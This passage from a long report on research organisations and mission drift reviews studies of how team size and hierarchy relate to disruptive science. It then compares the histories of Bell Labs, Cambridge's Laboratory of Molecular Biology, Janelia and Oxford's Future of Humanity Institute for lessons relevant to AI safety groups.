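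| Significantly more disruptive | 38 |
| No significant difference | 60 |
| Total | 320 |

On the same set of papers, the estimated effect of team size was −0.024 standard deviations with the original study's method and +0.006 with the critics' method. Comparing scientists with themselves lowered the estimate, and controlling for citations raised it. The length of the citation window mattered much less. Longer windows raised the estimate slightly, but under Lin, Li and Wu's explanation they should have lowered it.

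The 222 models use the same papers, so their results are not independent, and some models are better designed than others. It is especially hard to decide whether to control for citations. More citations can change a paper's score whoever wrote it, which is a reason to control for them. But people cite a paper after it is written, and a larger team may attract more citations because of its size, so controlling for them could remove part of the effect being measured. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that the negative effect was robust but so small that its practical relevance seemed questionable.

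### A second measure

Huang and Xie (2026) claimed to reverse the result in an October 2026 preprint, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They analysed 47 million papers and found that D falls steeply as reference lists grow to about 30 entries. They then randomly deleted references from papers with two or more authors until the lists were as short as those of single-author papers. Larger teams scored lower before the deletion and higher after it, whether the citation window was two years or thirty.

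Huang and Xie present this as a diagnosis, not as proof that larger teams cause more disruption. Even the diagnosis is open to doubt, because the references were deleted at random. Authors with room for only ten references would probably keep the ones closest to their own work, which random deletion often removes. A paper whose list was cut this way can therefore look more disruptive than one whose authors wrote a short list themselves, and only the larger teams' lists were cut.

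Their main argument uses a new measure, the One-Reference Disruption Index or 1D. It scores a paper against each of its references separately, as if that reference were the only one, and averages the results. Average 1D rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. To validate 1D, they tested whether it could identify papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs. Given one Nobel Prize-winning paper and one ordinary paper, 1D ranks the prize-winner higher 98% of the time, compared with 73% for D.

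The defenders, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They returned to the Bose–Einstein paper, which scores −0.55 on D and +0.61 on the new measure, 1D. Of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on D, and 106 of those had positive scores on 1D. So 1D hardly ever classes a famous paper as developing earlier work, even when the paper plainly did so.

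The 1D measure favours highly cited papers, because a paper scores below zero against one of its references only if more than half of the papers citing it also cite that reference. A paper with 1,000 citations therefore scores above zero against every reference with fewer than 500, and most references have far fewer. This weakens the Nobel test, since prize-winning papers are usually highly cited and would score well whether or not they displaced earlier work. Larger teams' papers also have somewhat more citations on average, which could raise their 1D scores in the same way.

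In their reply, Lin and colleagues found that, among papers with the same number of references, teams were more likely than single authors to have D scores in the lowest 5%. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing work, but it doesn't establish that small teams disrupt more, because a group of papers can be over-represented at both ends of the scale, as Nobel Prize-winning papers are.

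The two sides do not accept each other's measures, and their conclusions depend on choices about which reasonable statisticians disagree. Studies that report the effect of team size in standard deviations find only small effects, whether positive or negative, so the effect is not a good reason for a founder to refuse a tenth researcher.

### Flat and hierarchical teams

How a team works may matter more than its size. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, measured hierarchy by the share of a team's members who play leading roles. A team of ten has a ratio of 0.2 if it has two leaders and 0.5 if it has five. Most papers don't state who led the work, so the researchers estimated the ratio for about 16.4 million papers.

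Hierarchical teams produced work that was less novel and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers were cited more in the short term but had less influence in the long term. The same person in a team of the same size was more likely to produce disruptive work if the team was flat. This rules out the explanation that original people avoid hierarchies. However, the comparison relies on estimated roles and a contested idea of disruption. Leaders may also choose flat teams for exploratory projects and hierarchical teams for routine ones.

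Xu and colleagues also found that in more hierarchical teams, the people at the top were more productive and those beneath them were less so. If hierarchy is the cause, the people who decide how to organise a team may benefit from a structure that makes its work less original. This could happen without their intending it, because a long list of publications looks like success to them and to their funders.

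Teams can grow without becoming more hierarchical. Scientific teams have grown in every area of research, but *Not Just Large*, a 2026 study of 150,817 papers that state who did what, found that they had become flatter in every country it covered. The study measured hierarchy within single projects rather than the management layers in Arnold's argument, so a flat team may still work in an organisation with four layers of managers.

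### Laboratories and whole organisations

The number of authors on a paper is a poor guide to the size of an organisation. Twenty authors may come from ten universities and never work together again, and a laboratory with hundreds of staff may publish mostly papers with two or three authors. The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge became famous for small groups inside a larger institution. An organisation that fully accepted the original study's findings could still grow, as long as it added small teams and did not enlarge its existing ones.

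Permanent research groups are closer to this report's subject than temporary teams are. In *Research groups* (2015), Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker studied 398 life scientists who lead research groups in the UK. Larger groups published more papers, but a group twice the size published less than twice as many. Larger groups also published in journals with higher impact factors and were cited more, but both links were extremely weak.

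Cook and colleagues concluded that funders would get more output from many small groups than from a few large ones, unless a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student costs less than 20% as much as a principal investigator. If a principal investigator costs £100,000 a year, the threshold is £20,000. A postdoctoral researcher almost certainly costs more than that, but a PhD student on a modest stipend might not. The conclusion also assumes that the extra principal investigators would be as good as the existing ones. The figures are correlations, so they can't show what would happen to a particular group if it hired, because a scientist who already publishes a lot will find it easier to win money for more staff.

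Diminishing returns are a reason to be careful about hiring, but not mission drift. Cook and her colleagues also counted the kind of output that managers and funders can see. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that a group could improve on all three of the Cook study's measures by neglecting work that nobody counts.

The historian Rogers Hollingsworth compared whole research organisations by their major biomedical discoveries. He associated repeated discoveries with fairly small organisations in which scientists from different fields worked closely together, and fewer discoveries with organisations that had many separate departments and a heavy hierarchy. Of these studies, his is the most relevant to growth, but his successful organisations shared several features besides their size. A small institute with poor communication might do no better than a large one. Successful organisations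 can also attract money and grow, so a comparison needs to establish how large each one was before its discoveries.

### Original work and the mission

None of these researchers asked what an organisation was for, and a group's work can become more original as the group moves away from its mission. A group might exist to check whether other people's safety methods work. It would confirm some results, correct others and improve a few methods. Doing this well would give it low disruption scores, because later authors would cite its papers together with the originals. If its staff grew bored and began to publish startling papers on a fashionable topic, its scores might rise as it drifted from its mission.

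The choice of problem also affects team size. Large clinical trials and detectors for rare particles need many people, and Wu and colleagues accept that some kinds of research require the resources of large teams. A group may decide that its mission calls for such an experiment and hire fifty people to run it. Its papers might then look less disruptive than before, but cutting the staff back to five would only make the experiment impossible.

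The 2017 version of the study also has a finding about funding, which is closer to the worry about an organisation's own incentives. Wu, Wang and Evans looked at papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, and found that in this group small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggested that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, that applicants may write cautious ones in anticipation, or that a small team may feel bound to the plan it had promised.

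If applicants change their plans to suit a funder, or keep to a promised plan after a better idea has appeared, this is resource dependence. But if reviewers choose teams that were already doing cautious work, the money hasn't changed anyone's behaviour. To tell these apart, someone would have to compare the same teams' work before and after they received their grants.

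## Bell Labs, the Laboratory of Molecular Biology and Janelia

The histories of three laboratories cover a longer period than citation studies can. Bell Labs was the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. The Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge, England, belongs to the Medical Research Council (MRC), a public funder of research. The Janelia Research Campus, near Washington, D.C., belongs to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit whose leaders studied the other two laboratories before building Janelia. All three grew much larger than most AI safety groups, and each had to choose at some point between its purpose and something more comfortable or profitable.

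### A laboratory that telephone bills paid for

AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925 with around 4,000 staff, and by the early 1980s it employed about 25,000. Its mission was to improve telephone service. Most of the staff designed and tested equipment for the network, and about a tenth did research. Janelia's *Models of Inspiration*, a page on the laboratories that HHMI studied, repeats the common view that no industrial laboratory has been more successful than Bell Labs. Its best-known invention is the transistor, the electronic switch that modern computers depend on.

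Mervin Kelly, who ran Bell Labs for most of the 1950s, exempted researchers from the routines other staff followed. According to Heptarch's personal essay *Rebel Labs*, he treated fundamental research as "non-scheduled" work, with no deadlines or progress reports. So the research department kept its own way of working as Bell Labs grew to 25,000 people, mostly by adding engineers, and it remained much smaller than the engineering staff.

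AT&T's regulated monopoly funded Bell Labs. Its local telephone companies paid AT&T a small percentage of their revenue, part of which went to research. AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, paid for the design of the equipment it made. Regulators allowed the telephone companies to recover such costs from their customers.

Suppose 50 million customers each paid $10 a month and 1% of this went to research. The laboratory would receive 10 cents a month from each customer, or $60 million a year in total. Hardly anyone would notice the 10 cents, and few could avoid it, because most places had only one telephone company. But once a competitor can enter the market, it can skip the research and charge 10 cents less.

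This arrangement freed the scientists from deadlines, but AT&T still decided which inventions reached the public. In the 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, built an answering machine that recorded calls on magnetic tape. AT&T's managers kept it off the market, partly because they feared that people would use the telephone less if someone might be recording them. An answering machine would have improved the telephone service, so by holding it back AT&T put its own interest ahead of the mission. Bell Labs did not reach its full size until about fifty years later.

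On 1 January 1984, the settlement of a government antitrust case separated the local telephone companies from AT&T. AT&T kept most of Bell Labs but lost the local companies' payments, and it had to compete for long-distance customers. In 1996 it moved its equipment business and most of the laboratory into a new company, Lucent, which depended on sales for its income. When telephone companies stopped buying equipment after 2000, Lucent laid off much of its workforce. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and two years later the merged company withdrew from basic research in physics. Bell Labs still exists as part of Nokia, but it no longer has its old role in science.

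Loss of funding explains the end of that role better than size does. Bell Labs already had thousands of staff when its scientists invented the transistor in 1947, and many thousands more when they invented the light sensor used in early digital cameras in 1969. It retreated from basic research after losing its guaranteed income, and much of that retreat happened while the laboratory was shrinking.

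The break-up does not fully explain the decline of Bell Labs. Good research continued there for a time, including the work on cooling atoms with lasers that Steven Chu and his colleagues did in 1985, which later won a Nobel Prize. Competition, new owners and a collapse in the market all came within twenty years, and nobody can separate their effects with much confidence. Size may also have made it harder for the laboratory to survive. A foundation or a university might have taken over a laboratory of 200 people, but very few patrons could have paid for 25,000.

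It is also unclear whether Bell Labs' mission changed. Lucent's managers still wanted better telephone equipment. They gave up long-range research, which had been one way to get it, because a discovery that would take twenty years to make money was worth little to a company that might not survive for five years.

### Perutz's laboratory

The LMB grew out of a small MRC unit that the chemist Max Perutz led in Cambridge from 1947. When Francis Crick joined in 1949, he was one of four researchers there, according to the historical article *Francis Crick, cross-worlds influencer*. In the late 1950s a Soviet delegation asked to see the "Institute of Molecular Biology". Perutz took them to a shabby prefabricated hut, and one of them asked where he worked in winter. In *The Medical Research Council Laboratory of molecular biology*, Perutz gave his account of those years the heading "Haphazard growth",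 although the visitors had imagined that he chose a balanced team of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists.

In early 1962 the unit joined other groups in a new building as the LMB, and by 1976 it had four research divisions. According to Janelia, it never had more than 250 scientists and support staff, or more than 30,000 square feet of laboratory space, between 1950 and 1980. Today it has several hundred staff.

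Perutz, who led the laboratory until 1979, liked to say that good research needed no committees, reports, referees or interviews, only gifted people picked by a few good judges. The LMB had a governing board, but it was a handful of people, most of whom ran research divisions. Groups were small, and their leaders still did experiments. A leader who works at the next bench can see whether an experiment has failed, which removes much of the need for reports. The LMB's biography *Max Perutz (1914 – 2002)* describes him seeking out young scientists in the canteen to ask about their work, and insisting that they receive full responsibility and credit for it.

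Groups also shared expensive equipment, and the MRC funded the laboratory as a whole, so a scientist could try a new idea without first winning a grant. Such core funding is particularly useful to a group that wants to keep to its mission. A group funded project by project must describe its next three years in terms that a funder already likes. With a block of money for five years or more, it can drop a plan as soon as the evidence no longer supports it.

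The best example of this freedom dates from 1963, when the LMB's scientists had just won two Nobel Prizes and could easily have continued the work that won them. Sydney Brenner wrote to Perutz that most of the classical problems of molecular biology had been solved or soon would be, and that the future lay in studying how animals develop and how nervous systems work. He proposed to study a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. His first major paper on the worm's genetics did not appear until 1974, and the Nobel Prize for research on the worm came in 2002.

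This was a reasoned change of plan in the sense defined earlier. Brenner gave his reasons in advance, and the laboratory gave up years of easier results to act on them. But the conflict between mission and interest was fairly mild. Nobody had to lose a job for Brenner to start work on worms, and the MRC did not threaten to withdraw its money.

Counts of the LMB's Nobel laureates vary with who is included. *Building for the future* (Pelham, 2013) counts Fred Sanger, who already had a prize when the building opened, three more scientists who won in 1962, and another nine laureates over the next half-century, which makes 13. *Study explores the strategy behind one of the world's most successful labs*, from the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing (IfM), gives 12. Either count is extraordinary for a laboratory of this size, but it is a poor guide to the effects of growth. Eight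 of the laboratory's Nobel Prizes were for discoveries made between 1950 and 1980, when it had at most 250 staff. Prizes often come decades after the work, so the effect of later growth will not be visible in them for some time.

### A management study of the LMB

In 2024 *Nature* published a study of the LMB by Luka Gebel, Chander Velu and Antonio Vidal-Puig. They read its archive, including management and board meeting records, and interviewed senior scientists inside and outside the laboratory. According to King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024), their main conclusion was that a clear management strategy is important. This and Perutz's account of "haphazard growth" can both be true, though they sound like opposites, because Perutz was writing about how the groups came together. A laboratory can acquire its people by luck and still have firm rules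 about how they share money and machines.

Some of those rules affected scientists' incentives. IfM reports that management gave priority to requests from several groups for similar equipment. Suppose six groups each want a different £200,000 machine, and the laboratory can afford two. A group that asks alone has a one in three chance if the managers choose at random. If three groups can agree on one machine that suits them all, their request gets priority. Each group therefore has a selfish reason to learn what its neighbours are doing. The executive committee controlled spending on major technology, but left other decisions about scientific resources to the groups.

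The LMB also judged a team partly by whether other groups in the laboratory took up its tools and techniques. This addresses the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where people neglect whatever their managers can't measure. A researcher who builds a useful instrument for others may publish less, but managers can see who uses it. Adoption is also fairly hard to fake, since busy colleagues will not use a bad microscope for long. Scientists could still adopt each other's tools as a favour, and a tool that only outsiders need would score badly.

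According to a King's College London study, managers reviewed projects every five years and could end them, and small teams made it quicker to move people to new work. The study called this "failing fast". Applied without judgement, these reviews could have ended Brenner's work on the worm, because his major paper on it came six years after his first five years were up. The reviews could only work if the reviewers recognised promising work before it produced papers. Their own knowledge of the science helped them do this, as did the absence of strict publication targets.

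Gebel and his colleagues studied one laboratory that they already knew to be successful, and Velu himself described its status in Cambridge as "almost mythical". They did not compare it with an ordinary laboratory that also had small groups and shared equipment, and their archive could not make up for that. Their account of how the rules worked together is plausible and detailed, but a founder can't tell from it how much difference any one rule made.

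Stable core funding also carries a risk, because it replaces many small funders with one large one, a strong form of resource dependence. Times Higher Education's *Three UK research councils suspend funding opportunities* (2026) reported that the MRC put several of its main grant schemes on hold in late December 2025. Core funding spares scientists the search for a new grant at such a time. But the LMB depends on the same council, and a deep cut to its core funding would affect every group at once.

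### Janelia's cap on group size

HHMI traditionally paid individual scientists to work at universities. In 2001 it considered raising their number from 300 to 360 but decided to build a laboratory, Janelia, instead. Physics Today's *New Hughes center a biological reflection of the old Bell Labs* traces the plan to a sketch on a restaurant napkin. Gerald Rubin, who became Janelia's first director, and two other HHMI leaders then spent a couple of years developing it. In *Janelia Farm*, Rubin (2006) described the result as an experiment in the "social engineering of research communities".

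Janelia's planners wanted to know what Bell Labs and the LMB had in common. Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment* lists the shared features: small groups, leaders who did experiments, internal funding, excellent shared services, limited tenure and a culture that rewarded cooperation. Janelia adopted all of them. Its mission was to find important biomedical problems that needed new technology, and to bring biologists and tool-builders together to solve them.

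Groups could have no more than six members. Rubin took sociological research to show that people have meaningful interactions with no more than about 20 others. By that count, someone in a group of six has room for 15 people outside it, compared with only one for someone in a group of 20. The cap was therefore mainly a way to make groups talk to each other, in the hope that they would take on problems too large for any one group.

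Other research institutes that HHMI studied had made different choices, as Janelia records.

| Institute | Size of a research group | Money from outside |
|---|---|---|
| European Molecular Biology Laboratory | About 10 once established, with no fixed limit | Some grants allowed |
| Carnegie's Department of Embryology | A leader and up to 8 others | About half |
| Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory | 2 to 20 | About 80% |
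| Janelia, original design | Up to 6 | No government grants |

Carnegie's example shows that a cap can coexist with outside funding. But internal funding probably makes a cap easier to keep, because a leader who wins a large outside grant has money for more staff and a good reason to ask for an exception. Internal funding also meant that Janelia's leaders did not have to write grant applications. They did not have to teach or compete for tenure either, and the campus provided shared workshops, animal care and software. Rubin and O'Shea estimated in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (2019) that a new leader with two staff could do as much there as a group of five at a typical university.

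The cap limited the size of each group but not of the campus. By 2019 Janelia had more than 350 scientists. About 190 of them worked in 41 small laboratories, an average of between four and five each, and the rest belonged to larger project teams and shared services. Janelia had added the project teams to its design early on because its small laboratories often could not turn a promising tool into a reliable product for hundreds of users. An undated Janelia leaflet lists about 600 employees and an annual budget of $130 million.

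### What Janelia produced

Many of Janelia's results are tools, so their use by other scientists is some evidence of their value. Rubin and O'Shea reported that by 2019 Janelia had sent more than 5,600 samples of its fluorescent dyes to over 900 laboratories, and that 1,500 laboratories had received fruit-fly strains based on its methods. Three papers on its sensors for nerve-cell activity had more than 3,600 citations.

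Janelia also lists a Nobel Prize, which Eric Betzig shared in 2014 for a new kind of microscope. The prize is weaker evidence for Janelia's design than it appears, because Betzig and Harald Hess built the first version in Hess's living room before the campus opened. HHMI deserves credit for recognising and supporting the work, but small groups at Janelia did not produce it.

The map of the fruit fly's nervous system is a better example. When Janelia began the project in 2008, many experts thought it close to madness. Scientists had needed more than ten years to map the 302 nerve cells of Brenner's worm, and the fly has more than 166,000. Janelia's team published a map of 25,000 cells in 2020. Libertad Digital's *Recrean el mapa de las 166.000 neuronas de la mosca* (2026) reported in September that Janelia and its partners, the LMB and Google Research, had completed the map after almost two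 decades of work. Few university laboratories could have paid people for that long while they waited for imaging and computing to become cheap enough.

It is still hard to say whether Janelia was a better use of the money than funding 60 more university scientists would have been. Rubin and O'Shea, who both worked for HHMI, O'Shea as its president, were confident that Janelia had done work that nobody else would have done in the same time, but they expected to wait another decade to learn how much its tools mattered.

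### A drift that the cap did not prevent

Rubin and O'Shea acknowledged in their article that, without pressure from management against it, Janelia underwent a "slow, steady drift" towards a more conventional environment. Its scientists became more concerned with continuing successful programmes and documenting their own achievements, and less willing to take risks or work across fields.

Janelia had tiny groups, no government grants and no tenure, yet it still began to lose the features its founders had designed into it. The cap on group size was clearly not enough. One cause lay outside Janelia. Nearly all its scientists would eventually need jobs elsewhere, and other employers judge scientists by their place in the list of authors on a paper. A young researcher who spent five years improving a colleague's microscope might be doing exactly what Janelia wanted and still damage her own prospects.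 People in a research group of five would have the same problem if they hoped to move to a university later.

Janelia was also growing in those years, so growth could have contributed. But Rubin and O'Shea did not blame it, and their remedy involved further growth. They planned to add a third area of research and increase the number of group leaders from about 45 to 60. Each area would last 15 years, staggered so that one closed and a new one opened every five years.

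They chose a fixed term because they did not trust anyone to recognise the right time to stop. If a field succeeded, other funders would become interested and Janelia's help would matter less. If it failed, Janelia should give up on it. In both cases the people working in the field would have good reasons to ask for a few more years, and setting the date in advance avoids that argument. Closing a field would not be a judgement on its scientists, who could compete to keep their HHMI funding at another institution. Those who did not keep it would receive money to help them move.

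### Two programmes closed early

Janelia's 15-year plan lasted seven years. In June 2026 it announced a large project on *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult, which lets scientists watch its whole brain at work. The leaders expect the number of scientists working on the fish to rise from about 10 to 100 or more, according to Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026). To make room, Janelia is closing both programmes it started under the plan. One began in 2019 and the other in 2022, according to McMurray's *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (2026). Six to eight rodent laboratories must wind down in roughly three years, and each of their leaders will get $1 million to help with the move.

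Rubin told McMurray that the programmes supported first-rate scientists but failed a test, because their work would happen even if Janelia did not do it. He and O'Shea had described almost the same test in 2019, so he did not invent it to justify the closures. Janelia had grown, and the comfortable choice was to let two respected programmes run for their remaining years. Its leaders closed them for a reason that came from the founding mission. On their account, Janelia is a counterexample to the claim that growth always turns a research organisation away from its purpose.

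Their account is open to challenge. The people who made the decision did not lose their laboratories because of it, and an ambitious new project can serve a leader's reputation as well as the mission. Outside scientists disagreed about the project's merits. Kenneth Miller of Columbia University thought Janelia had probably picked the right animal for the problem, while Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington was dismayed to see so much money go to a "niche topic of uncertain value" when funds were short elsewhere. If the fish project fails and the leaders close it as readily as they closed the others, that would be a good sign of their intentions.

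The decision also damaged Janelia's safeguard against drift. A group leader told McMurray that four or five years was enough time to set up long-term experiments but not to turn them into papers that other employers would recognise. Core funding had been stable for Janelia as a whole but not for its groups, which had no other funder because Janelia had barred their leaders from seeking outside money.

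Anyone who joins Janelia now has a reason to publish early and often, in case the leaders change their minds again. Rubin and O'Shea wanted to prevent that behaviour. The history of the fly map suggests that long projects could suffer. Seven years after starting, the team was still five years away from its map of 25,000 cells. If the leaders had then decided that something else was more exciting, Janelia would have had little to show for the money.

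A fixed term and the freedom to change course protect the mission from different dangers, but an organisation can't fully have both. If leaders always honour the term, staff stay willing to take risks, but a project continues even when there is no longer a good reason for it. Leaders who can close any project at any time avoid that waste, but they make every project feel temporary. Janelia could have compromised by publishing in advance the conditions under which it would end a programme early.

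### Laboratories chosen for their success

HHMI's planners chose Bell Labs and the LMB as models because their results were, in Rubin's word, "offscale". It is hard to learn from such places because nobody writes about the unsuccessful laboratories that had the same rules. Suppose 160 research institutes had small groups and internal funding, and 40 did not. If one in twenty of each kind became famous, eight of the famous institutes would have these features and two would not. A visitor to all ten would conclude that small groups and internal funding had caused their success, although they had made no difference.

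Janelia is partly free of this problem, because HHMI committed itself to the design before anyone knew how it would turn out. But it is only one laboratory, it had more money and better equipment than almost any imitator would have, and like Hollingsworth's successful organisations it combined several features.

Because of the selection problem, the three laboratories cannot show how often organisations keep to their mission as they grow, and we cannot safely credit any particular rule with their success. The LMB can still serve as a counterexample, however we came to hear of it. If it did grow from four researchers to a few hundred people and continue to pursue its mission, then growth does not always turn a research organisation away from its mission.

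A laboratory's fame is also a poor measure of how closely it follows its mission. In 1964 two physicists at Bell Labs, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, found faint radiation left over from the early universe while using an antenna built for satellite communication. The discovery won them a Nobel Prize but did not improve telephone service.

### Tests that nature or customers could apply

Perhaps these laboratories stayed honest because tests soon exposed their mistakes. Perutz could compare a proposed protein structure with X-ray measurements. Engineers at Bell Labs could place a call through a new switch and listen, and other laboratories can see whether a dye from Janelia glows in their cells. Research on AI alignment, as noted earlier, lacks such feedback.

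The objection is strong, and it affects what an AI safety group can learn from Perutz. He could do without reports and referees because experiments did much of the same checking. An LMB scientist whose ideas were wrong would eventually find that the measurements did not fit them. A funder that gives an alignment group the same freedom may remove outside scrutiny from people whose mistakes nothing else will expose. Stable core funding would still protect the group from a funder's changing tastes, but it would give the same protection to a group that had drifted from its mission.

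A clear test, however, keeps an organisation to whatever the test measures, which may not be its mission. Researchers could use X-ray data to show that a protein structure was correct, but not that it was worth ten years of work. The test that Janelia's leaders used in 2026 was not clear at all, because nobody can observe what other laboratories would have done without Janelia. Lucent faced the clearest test in any of these histories, because sales figures are precise and arrive every three months. Its managers responded by cutting the research that could not improve the next set of figures.

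AI safety groups could borrow the LMB's practice of asking whether colleagues use a team's tools. This would be informative for some work, such as software that helps researchers inspect a model, but only if colleagues can tell whether a tool works. At the LMB, colleagues found out from their own experiments. If the members of a safety group share a mistaken idea of what makes an AI system safe, a tool built on that idea could be very popular.

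## The Future of Humanity Institute, from three researchers to forty and then closure

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied humanity's long-term prospects and was part of Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy from 2005. It could not test most of its ideas on X-ray data or paying customers. It grew from three salaried researchers and a director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to about 40 staff, then shrank, and closed in 2024.

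The fullest account of those years is the final report by Sandberg, who worked at the institute from January 2006 until it closed. He warns that the report is neither complete nor unbiased. For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff, some of whom blamed the institute's own management. His article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that receives money from Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's largest donor. Oxford answered his detailed questions with a short statement it had already published, so the university's side comes mostly from other people.

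### Too small to choose its own questions

FHI began as a three-year project, paid for by a small part of a gift to Oxford from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. The school that Martin funded at Oxford gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or less than £200,000 a year. FHI also needed academic grants, but in Sandberg's experience academic funders preferred established subjects within one discipline.

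The EU funded FHI's first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, from 2006 to 2008. The researchers wrote what the grant required and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about most. Sandberg's report reproduces a comment from a member of the institute, who said that private donors might decide not to give because of the less relevant work FHI had done for academic grants, although FHI had done that work only because it lacked private money.

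The small institute was a great success by the usual academic measures. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg accepts that FHI may have done a fair amount of this work to satisfy its grants, which a funder could not have detected by counting papers. Academics from outside the institute also sat on its appointment panels, which limited recruitment to people whose work those academics could follow.

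When FHI had funding with fewer restrictions, it went back to its own questions, which suggests that funders had constrained it without changing its aims. For example, the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to study whether insurers were endangering the whole industry by relying on the same few models of catastrophe risk. Sandberg thought the work useful but not a natural fit, while Ough writes that the funding obliged FHI to do it. FHI later passed the subject on to a collaboration with another Oxford institute instead of building a permanent insurance team, whose members' careers would have depended on more insurance research.

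### Money with few conditions

FHI's funding rose substantially after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI. The book had begun in 2009 as a chapter of a work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential). Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times as much as FHI's main funders had given it between 2005 and 2016.

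Sandberg writes that the unrestricted grants left FHI free to expand wherever it thought it could do the most good. Staff could set up their own teams, with wide autonomy. In 2017 Allan Dafoe started one on how governments and companies should manage AI, which eventually became the largest. Another team worked on pandemics and biological weapons. FHI had found that many applicants were too attached to narrow topics, so in 2018 it began a two-year programme where young researchers could learn to work across disciplines.

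The institute had therefore been more constrained when it was small. It still depended on funders after it grew, because it relied heavily on a single foundation. This seems to have done little harm, but the foundation and FHI wanted much the same things, so it is unknown what would have happened if they had disagreed.

FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 grant. Sandberg attributes this to the faculty's limited administrative capacity to hire and its later hiring freezes. A donor could fund ten more researchers, but only the university could employ them. As money became easier to get, the faculty's permission became the resource FHI most needed and the hardest to replace.

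### Forty people and very little management

Bostrom wanted to protect gifted people from distraction, so his researchers did not have to teach and the institute held very few planning meetings. He also protected his own time. Tanya Singh, who held several senior administrative jobs at FHI over five years, told Ough that she knocked on Bostrom's door only seven or eight times.

An informal structure can work for four people, but with 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, FHI needed someone to assign responsibilities and deal with the university. In his list of failures, Sandberg writes that such a structure cannot survive beyond a certain size. An organisation has to replace it gradually, without creating too much administration or leaving too many decisions with one person, and in his opinion FHI "somewhat failed" to do this.

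Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who led the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom considered the letter well-meant but told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

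Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, that a good part of the institute's research was of low quality, and that Bostrom had led autocratically and overridden signs of trouble. She thought his stubbornness might suit a philosopher, but not the head of an institute in a difficult political position.

FHI's problem was nearly the opposite of the one described in *Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, because its head, Bostrom, was absorbed in research and managed too little. Growth had also brought in people who might have managed FHI for him. Senior staff later discussed hiring a chief executive and leaving Bostrom in charge of research, but never did. By the summer of 2022 both Cotton-Barratt and Singh had left.

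### Short contracts as a filter

The university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years, which let it take a chance on unusual people. Sandberg guesses FHI offered an extension to about 30% of those it hired. He adds that the short contracts favoured people who loved the work over careerists.

Short contracts can do this because people who mainly want a secure career may not apply, and because managers can choose whom to keep. The second effect depends on the managers' judgement. Suppose FHI hires 100 people, 60 of whom put the mission first, and extends 30 contracts. If the managers can recognise commitment fairly well, they might keep 24 of the 60 and six of the other 40, which would raise the share who put the mission first to 80%. If they choose only by cleverness, and cleverness is unrelated to commitment, they will keep about 18 and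 12, and the share will still be 60%.

Short contracts could also have had the opposite effect, as the prospect of having to find another job did at Janelia. FHI's researchers had even less time than Janelia's, but many later went to AI companies, think tanks and government, where a place in a list of authors probably counts for less than at a university. A short contract may therefore do less damage when the next employer also cares about the mission.

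However, an institute that relies on short contracts has to keep hiring. Suppose it has 40 people on three-year contracts and extends 30% of them. In a typical year about 13 contracts end, four people stay and nine leave, so it needs nine recruits to remain the same size. If its host stops all hiring, only 12 of the 40 will be left after three years, even if nobody resigns early. FHI's short contracts helped it avoid careerists, but they also meant it could survive only if the faculty let it hire.

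### What the faculty gained and lost

The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Relations had been poor for years, and each side had reasonable complaints. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, an FHI administrator had to read and write 308 emails before the institute could use the money. Staff jokingly made this amount of work a unit, "the Oxford".

The university, in turn, found FHI careless. Ough reports that staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without completing risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and failed to cancel it, which left the faculty with the monthly bill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg also accepts some of the blame, writing that FHI invested too little in university politics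 and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages.

These quarrels were about small things, but the two organisations also valued different kinds of work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty prized much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI prized ideas that could improve the world. Open Philanthropy's money probably widened this gap. FHI's early academic grants had distracted it, but they had also made it produce work that other academics could recognise. With fewer obligations to funders, FHI had less reason to write papers that might have impressed the faculty.

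Growth made the arrangement worse for the faculty. Each new researcher needed a contract and perhaps a visa, but did no teaching and might publish little that a philosopher would cite. FHI eventually became larger than the faculty that housed it, according to Ough, and most of its staff were not philosophers. The faculty's own mission was to teach and study philosophy, so if its administrators had spent most of their time on a bigger institute that did something else, someone could fairly have accused the faculty of mission drift.

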